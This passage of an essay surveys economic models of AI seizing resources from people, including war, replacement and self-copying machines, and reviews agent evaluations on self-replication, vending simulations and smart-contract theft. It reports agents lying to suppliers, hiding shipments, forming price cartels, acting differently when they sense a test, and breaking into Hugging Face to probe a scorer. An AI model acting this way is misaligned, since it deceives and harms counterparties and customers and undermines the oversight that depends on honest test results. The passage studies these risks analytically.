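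Thompson's equations don't support his claim that human welfare gets worse from each case to the next. People get the highest payoff in the model both when they can punish theft and when they are paid in advance. If the AI ignores them, they live at subsistence but nobody robs them. This could be better or worse than being taxed, depending on amounts that Thompson doesn't specify.

### When the land is worth more without the people

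Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This conclusion doesn't cover an AI that could do better by replacing people.

Suppose an AI gets 25 a year by taxing the people who live on some land, but would get 80 a year by removing them and using the land itself. Then T is 25, and S and s are both 80. The condition for holding back becomes 0 ≥ 55, which is false for every value of δ, so the AI takes the land however patient it is.

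Thompson rules this out by assuming that s is smaller than T, and defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc better than people, its computing power might be more valuable for designing spacecraft, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to them. This is a good reason to use people's labour if they are there anyway. But people also need land, water and energy, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their output is worth more than what the AI could make with those resources.

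Patience gives the AI more reason to preserve next year's harvest, but it can also make the AI more dangerous by giving it more reason to invest in replacing the farmers. Suppose the AI would have to spend 1,000 once to clear the land and build its own machines, and would then gain an extra 55 a year, worth 55/(1 − δ) in total. If δ is 0.9, the gain is worth 550, so the AI leaves people where they are and taxes them. If the AI is more patient and δ is 0.95, the gain is worth 1,100, so it removes them.

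The AI would make this comparison separately for each piece of land. It would leave people on land where taxing them yields more than its own machines would, just as people in Gans's model keep resources that are too hard to turn into paperclips. Whether the people the AI taxes survive depends on how much of that land there is.

In a related argument, Bengio and colleagues think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator, because companies are designing it to do what people do. A predator that hunts its prey to extinction loses its own food, but an invasive species that fills the same niche as a native one doesn't need the native species.

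Bengio and colleagues also argue that negotiation depends on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other. An AI too weak to overpower people may make a deal with them, but Bengio and colleagues expect such a deal to last only until the AI can take over.

They and Thompson disagree mainly about whether a powerful AI would continue to need people. In the land example, suppose the AI's own machines would yield 10 in the first year and 10 more each year after that. If clearing the land is free, the AI does better to tax people in the first two years, even if they can't defend themselves. In the third year, its machines would yield 30, more than the 25 it collects in tax. People then need some way to resist, because their usefulness no longer protects them.

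### Bargains that end in war

If people see that an AI will soon be able to overpower them, they may fight while they still have a good chance of winning. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein studies this danger with the bargaining model of war that political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

Two sides dispute some resources. They can divide them peacefully or fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. If the AI wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d, the AI expects a share of p(1 − d) from war and people expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides therefore prefer peace to war if the AI's share is between

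p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Suppose there are 100 units, war would destroy 20, and each side is equally likely to win. Each expects 40 from war, so any division that gives the AI between 40 and 60 is better for both. (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what people expect from war, not what the AI can have once they receive that amount.)

The two sides may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 units from war, and no division of the 100 units can give both that much. But because war wastes some of the units, both sides can be somewhat overconfident and still reach a deal. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, for example, each expects only 48 units from war.

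Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree unusually widely about their chances of winning a war. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of winning, there are no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from, and the two sides may analyse information in different ways. Many people may also assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent. If people in the example are certain they would win, they demand at least 80 units. The AI accepts the remaining 20 only if it thinks its chance of winning is 25% or less.

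War can also happen when both sides agree about the odds, if those odds are about to change. Suppose the two sides have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. The AI would win a war this year with probability 0.2 and a war next year with probability 0.9. A war would destroy 20 units of that year's resources, and the winner of a war this year would also get all 100 units next year.

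- If people fight this year, they expect 0.8 × 180, or 144 units.
- If they make peace, they can get at most 100 this year. The AI would expect 72 from a war next year, so they can get at most 28 then, for a total of 128.

People therefore attack, even if the AI offers them everything this year. The AI expects only 36 units from this war. Both sides would do better if the AI gave people all 100 units this year and 50 next year, since people would have 150 and the AI 50. But the AI can't credibly promise this, because next year it would expect 72 units from fighting, more than the 50 it would keep.

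Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capabilities would make such conflicts more likely. He also points out that some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI that agrees to keep an off-switch, for example, becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

Once a war has begun, both sides may want to limit it but have trouble agreeing on the limits. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Mutual restraint and total war are both equilibria. Human armies can rely on obvious limits such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no civilians or territory, so people may have nothing comparable to spare in exchange for AIs sparing their cities.

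Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast their capabilities grow, and a physical territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. He restricts his analysis to AIs about as powerful as humanity. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the resources, a deal would still be possible, but under the same formula people would get only between 1 and 2 units out of 100.

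### Machines that make more machines

AI systems could also leave people with nothing without any fight or threat. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that buy machines run by software. The software determines how much of a machine's output is new machines and how much is goods for people. Each machine copies its software onto the machines it makes. People control the electricity but can't change the software.

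Suppose machines wear out after one round of production, and H machines sharing 100 units of electricity produce 400H/(H + 100) units in total. With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of it replaces the old machines and the other half is goods for people, which is the most they can get with any number of machines. With 300 machines, all 300 units of output have to go into replacements, so people get nothing.

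Now suppose there are 100 machines that each make one copy of themselves, and an error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies. If buyers can't tell the difference, it gets as much electricity as the others. Its descendants increase by 10% a round, so there are about 11 after 25 rounds. Ely and Szentes call a market equilibrium stable if altered machines like this can't spread. When nobody can observe the software, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines make only machines.

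The efficient equilibrium can be stable if buyers know exactly what software each machine has, because the price of machines that make too many copies can then fall to zero. Firms no longer profit from making extra copies, so they don't give these machines enough electricity to multiply.

The main result is that knowing almost exactly how many copies a machine made isn't enough. Suppose buyers can measure this number with an error of at most 0.1, and errors close to that limit are rare. A normal machine, which makes one copy, can then have a reading of up to 1.1, so only a higher reading proves that something is wrong.

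| Copies made by the altered machine | Chance that buyers detect it | Growth per round if they scrap all copies from detected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | Falls by about 8% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | Rises by about 0.5% |

(The figures are for errors whose likelihood falls linearly from its highest value at zero to nothing at the limit.) A machine that makes slightly too many copies can spread because its chance of detection is even smaller than its advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that such a machine exists whenever the measurements are less than perfectly accurate.

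The proof doesn't establish how quickly these machines take over. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1 and buyers scrapped everything they detected, the fastest-growing altered machines would need about 14,000 rounds to double in number. People would have plenty of time to correct the software or pass a law against machines that copy themselves, but the model includes neither response. The result is more worrying if measurements are poor or machines reproduce quickly.

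The machines use no force, threats or bargaining, so they have no power under the extraction definition, even though people lose all 100 units of goods they could have had. An observer looking only for seizures or hard bargains would miss this loss.

### Owners who no longer need workers

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants may still make other people poorer. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers what could happen if a small elite controls AI and robots that can replace most human work. He calls this possibility unlikely but catastrophic, and his essay contains no formal model.

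Owners of capital have always needed people as workers, and governments have needed them as soldiers. Carvalho argues that this dependence helps support democracy, public education and the welfare state. If AI removes that dependence, elites lose a reason to share what they have.

Olson's ruler, who collects half of all output, shows how this could work. Suppose a school costs the ruler 10 and raises output by 30 by making people more productive. He collects 15 of the increase, so he builds the school. If machines later do most of the work and the school raises output by only 8, he collects just 4 of the increase, so he closes it. He may still collect as much as before, but from machines. Carvalho suggests that, in the extreme case, elites might see no reason for most people to exist once machines could provide the same services with less energy.

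He also doubts that comparative advantage would protect people. If people have to compete with AI, they may invest less in learning new skills, and their productivity could collapse. In the land example, the 25 that the AI collects in tax would then shrink, and the value of replacing people would rise.

A weakness of this argument is that many countries already support people who don't work, such as pensioners. Voters, family ties and moral beliefs all help explain this, so economic dependence can't be the only reason for sharing. Carvalho worries that these other reasons would weaken once elites no longer needed everyone else, but without a model he can't say by how much.

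The companies that supply AI could also extract resources from other firms. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year without AI and 160 with the best AI, before paying for it. It adopts the AI and dismisses most of its workers. If it later had to use an inferior AI, it would earn only 40. The supplier can now charge almost 120, which leaves the firm with little more than 40, down from 100 before it adopted AI. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm that foresaw it would insist on a long-term price before dismissing anyone, or would keep enough workers to be able to return to working without AI.

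Hold-up depends on suppliers being few or acting together. If many companies could offer equally good AI, competition would keep the price down. Carvalho therefore proposes stronger competition policy, and he wants advanced countries outside the United States to develop their own AI systems. Competition would help the dismissed workers less, because cheaper AI makes it easier to replace them.

### How the assumptions change the outcome

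| Model | Are people productive for the AI or its owners? | Can people leave? | Are there several AIs? | Which promises or threats are credible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Only if trade yields more than taking | Not modelled | No | Not modelled | The AI uses every region that yields more than it costs, unless it cares enough about that region |
| Thompson, punishment | Yes | Not needed | No | People's threat to punish | The AI trades |
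| Thompson, competition | Yes | Yes | Yes | People's threat to leave | A patient AI takes only part of what people have |
| Thompson, single AI | Yes | No | No | None needed | A patient AI takes only part of what people produce |
| Thompson, single AI that can use the land better | Less than the AI's own machines | No | No | None | The AI takes the land |
| Thompson, payment in advance | Yes | No | Possibly | People's promise to deliver | A patient AI pays; an impatient one ignores people |
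| Goldstein | Not needed | No | Possibly | None about the future if power is shifting quickly | War is possible even though both sides would prefer a deal |
| Ely and Szentes | They supply electricity | Not modelled | Yes | Not modelled | People get nothing in the only stable equilibrium, unless buyers know the software exactly |
| Carvalho | No | Not discussed | A few companies may dominate | Elites may abandon existing commitments | Elites lose a reason to share |

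## What has been measured of AI systems' ability to acquire resources

In Gans's model, the paperclip AI takes everything if its goal has no upper limit and each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up. The model includes no measurements of either condition. Researchers have since tested whether AI agents can obtain money and computing power, run a business and steal digital funds. These agents are language models, such as Claude or GPT, with tools for actions like sending emails or running programs.

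Some of the tests measure earning, others bargaining, and others taking. Earning doesn't have to involve extraction. For example, a vending machine earns money by selling people drinks they want. The tests also differ in whether they measure ability or inclination. If a tester tells an agent to make as much money as it can, the result shows how well the agent can do so, but not whether it would seek money without being told to.

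### Obtaining money and computing power

An AI that copied itself would need computing power to run the copies and a way to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and includes results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that test the skills needed for self-replication. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

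On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded on those tests more than 60% of the time. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running, but not obtaining money. In a separate comparison, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves and keeping the copies running.

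The tests measure the ability to acquire resources. Buying computing power is ordinary trade, while copying a model's weights without permission would be closer to taking, although the owner would still have the original.

A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage without anyone noticing. An agent with one try at each of four stages, and a 60% chance of passing each, would complete all four about 13% of the time. Its chances would be much better if it could fail unnoticed and try again, so they depend heavily on how closely people are watching. The institute warns that its tasks are simplified and that success in them doesn't guarantee success in the real world. It had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

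### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether an agent could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. They noted that this also tests the ability to acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical AI disasters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule.

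The company Andon Labs has since released a harder version of the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

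The table gives average balances and conduct from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Some of the conduct comes from a separate "arena", where several agents run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Balance after a year alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods they never charged it for |
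| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |

The best agent on *Vending-Bench 2*, Astra, turned $500 into about $15,500, or 31 times its starting balance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

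Running the agents for a simulated year also costs $810 in fees to the model's provider with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting these fees and the starting $500, Astra gained $14,205 and Sol $13,824, a smaller gap than the one between their balances, though the fees are real money and the balances are simulated. The fees measure the cost of earning, not the cost of strength in Gans's model, because a larger bank balance from selling drinks doesn't by itself let an agent take anything from someone who resists.

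### Invented offers and price cartels

The simulation also measures bargaining, because agents have to negotiate with suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. The agent then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In bargaining theory terms, the agent invented a better outside option. How much it extracted depends on what the new supplier would have charged without the lie, which we can't tell from a single run.

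Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had access to the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose. This excludes ordinary mistakes about prices, which are common.

In the arena, agents can also gain at their customers' expense by fixing prices together. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also directed rivals to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate at a large markup to those that badly needed stock. But cartels were hard to maintain. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Each seller in a cartel gains by undercutting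 the agreed price, just as Ann gained by keeping her grain after agreeing to a swap.

In the simulation, GPT-6 Sol regularly kept goods that suppliers never charged it for. This was the closest thing to taking, because the suppliers lost the goods, although the agent used no force or threats.

### Whether the agents wanted the money

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is told to maximise its bank balance and that nothing else will count. The test can't show whether an agent wants more resources for their own sake, because it gives the agent that goal, as Gans does when he assumes that his AI wants paperclips. It also can't show whether an agent would stop when it had enough, because the instructions set no limit.

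The agents' methods are better evidence of their inclinations, because only some of them lied even though they all had the same goal. Astra earned the most without lying, so a high score doesn't require deceit. Opus 5.5 turned down cartels that Opus 5 had joined, so models from the same company can differ in how they pursue the same goal.

An agent may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports a case from Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth, so its low score may reflect suspicion as well as a lack of business skill. The UK AI Security Institute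 also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found a few cases in which models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Honesty in a simulation may therefore not carry over to real settings, and an agent may cheat in one partly because it believes nobody is real.

### Shops with real customers

Real shops have been harder for agents to run than simulated ones. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office to see how the simulated results would carry over. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with total sales of more than $14,000. The agents chose the stock and prices, but Andon Labs could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. The sales figure doesn't show whether the machines made a profit.

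In December 2025, two Claude agents ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, one as the shopkeeper and the other as its chief executive. According to Futurism, they started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the journalists had manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, which means people extracted resources from the AI by persuasion alone. The same page links to a September 2026 report on an AI-run shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

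Claude Opus 4.6 later averaged just over $8,000 in the simulation, which Futurism presents as a major improvement on the kiosk. Both the model and the setting changed, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference is due to a better model. Simulated customers buy according to a formula based on price, weather and time of year, whereas the kiosk's customers spent weeks trying to trick the shopkeeper.

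### How much an agent could steal

Xiao, Killian and colleagues directly measured, in dollars, how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money without a person approving each payment. They ran every test on a simulated copy of the system, so nobody lost any money.

Xiao and colleagues first tested models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together succeeded against 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some models may have read about these thefts during training, so the researchers also did a separate count of contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models succeeded against 19 of these, for at most $4.6 million. Two flaws account for 92% of that sum.

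The total therefore depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held. Measuring in dollars still shows differences that a count of successes would miss. In one case, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million.

These amounts don't include the cost of finding a contract worth attacking. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues therefore tested two agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. The search used up nearly all of the prize, as effort does in a contest between equal rivals with high decisiveness.

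Even that small profit depends on nobody else exploiting the flaws first. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Without that money, GPT-5 would have lost about $780 instead of making a profit. Someone else rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

The cost of theft is falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model processed per successful theft fell by 70%, so the same budget would pay for about 3.4 times as many thefts. The cost of a whole search may not have fallen by the same proportion, because most of the spending went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

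The victims' losses are easy to define here, as they are when a gunman takes a wallet. But the researchers told the agents to look for flaws, so the evaluation measures ability rather than inclination. They also started each agent with a million units of the system's currency, so the results don't show whether an agent that begins with nothing, like Gans's AI, could finance its first theft.

### A game in which agents can rob each other

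In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), language-model agents compete for scarce food and land. They can trade with or rob each other, and a robbery can lead to an explicit agreement that one agent will obey the other. The researchers measured conflict as the share of actions that were robberies.

The agents gradually formed chains of obedience until all were under a single dominant agent. The result resembles the jungle's strength relation, except that the agents' own encounters determine which one dominates.

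This game measures how agents take resources from each other, and it gives some evidence of their inclination to do so because they can choose to trade instead. But the researchers made resources scarce and built robbery and obedience into the rules. They claim only that the simulation has the structure of Hobbes's theory, not that the agents have the psychology he attributed to people. The experiments on producing and plundering with human subjects have the same limitation, though those subjects already want money. The agents also date from 2024 or earlier, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of current models.

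### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems several times in 2026. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

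Learning how a test is scored is not extraction in the sense of these models, because one agent can have that knowledge without depriving anyone else of it. The attack is still evidence about the agents' inclinations, because they went beyond their authorised task. It suggests that they would break rules to do well in a test, but an agent can do that without wanting more money or computing power.

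### From a test score to a place in the ranking

In the jungle model, strength is the ability to take what someone else holds, and none of these evaluations measures it. GPT-6 Sol finished the three-model arena with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5. Sol was better at making money under the arena's rules, but this doesn't show that it could have taken Opus 5.5's money.

Real victims can also call the police, freeze an account, warn others or ask the company that runs the agent to switch it off. In a simulation, the designer decides which of these responses are possible. An agent that takes money from a copy of a contract has shown that it can find the flaw, but it hasn't had to escape with the money or keep it.

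An agent's strength depends on its access as well as its skill. A mediocre agent that can move a firm's money may be able to take more than an excellent agent with no access to an account. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly let agents transfer assets, and this access could raise an agent's strength without changing its test scores.

A low score doesn't prove that an agent is weak, because models can deliberately do badly on tests when instructed to. The institute had not caught any model doing so without being instructed.

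These evaluations also don't measure Gans's cost-of-strength function. Estimating it would require setting the same agent against increasingly well-defended targets and recording how much it spent to overcome each one. The smart-contract study gives only the cost of one search through the targets that happened to be available, so it can't show whether the next, better defended target would cost slightly more to rob or a thousand times more. In Gans's model, that difference determines whether the AI stops partway up the strength ranking or reaches the top.
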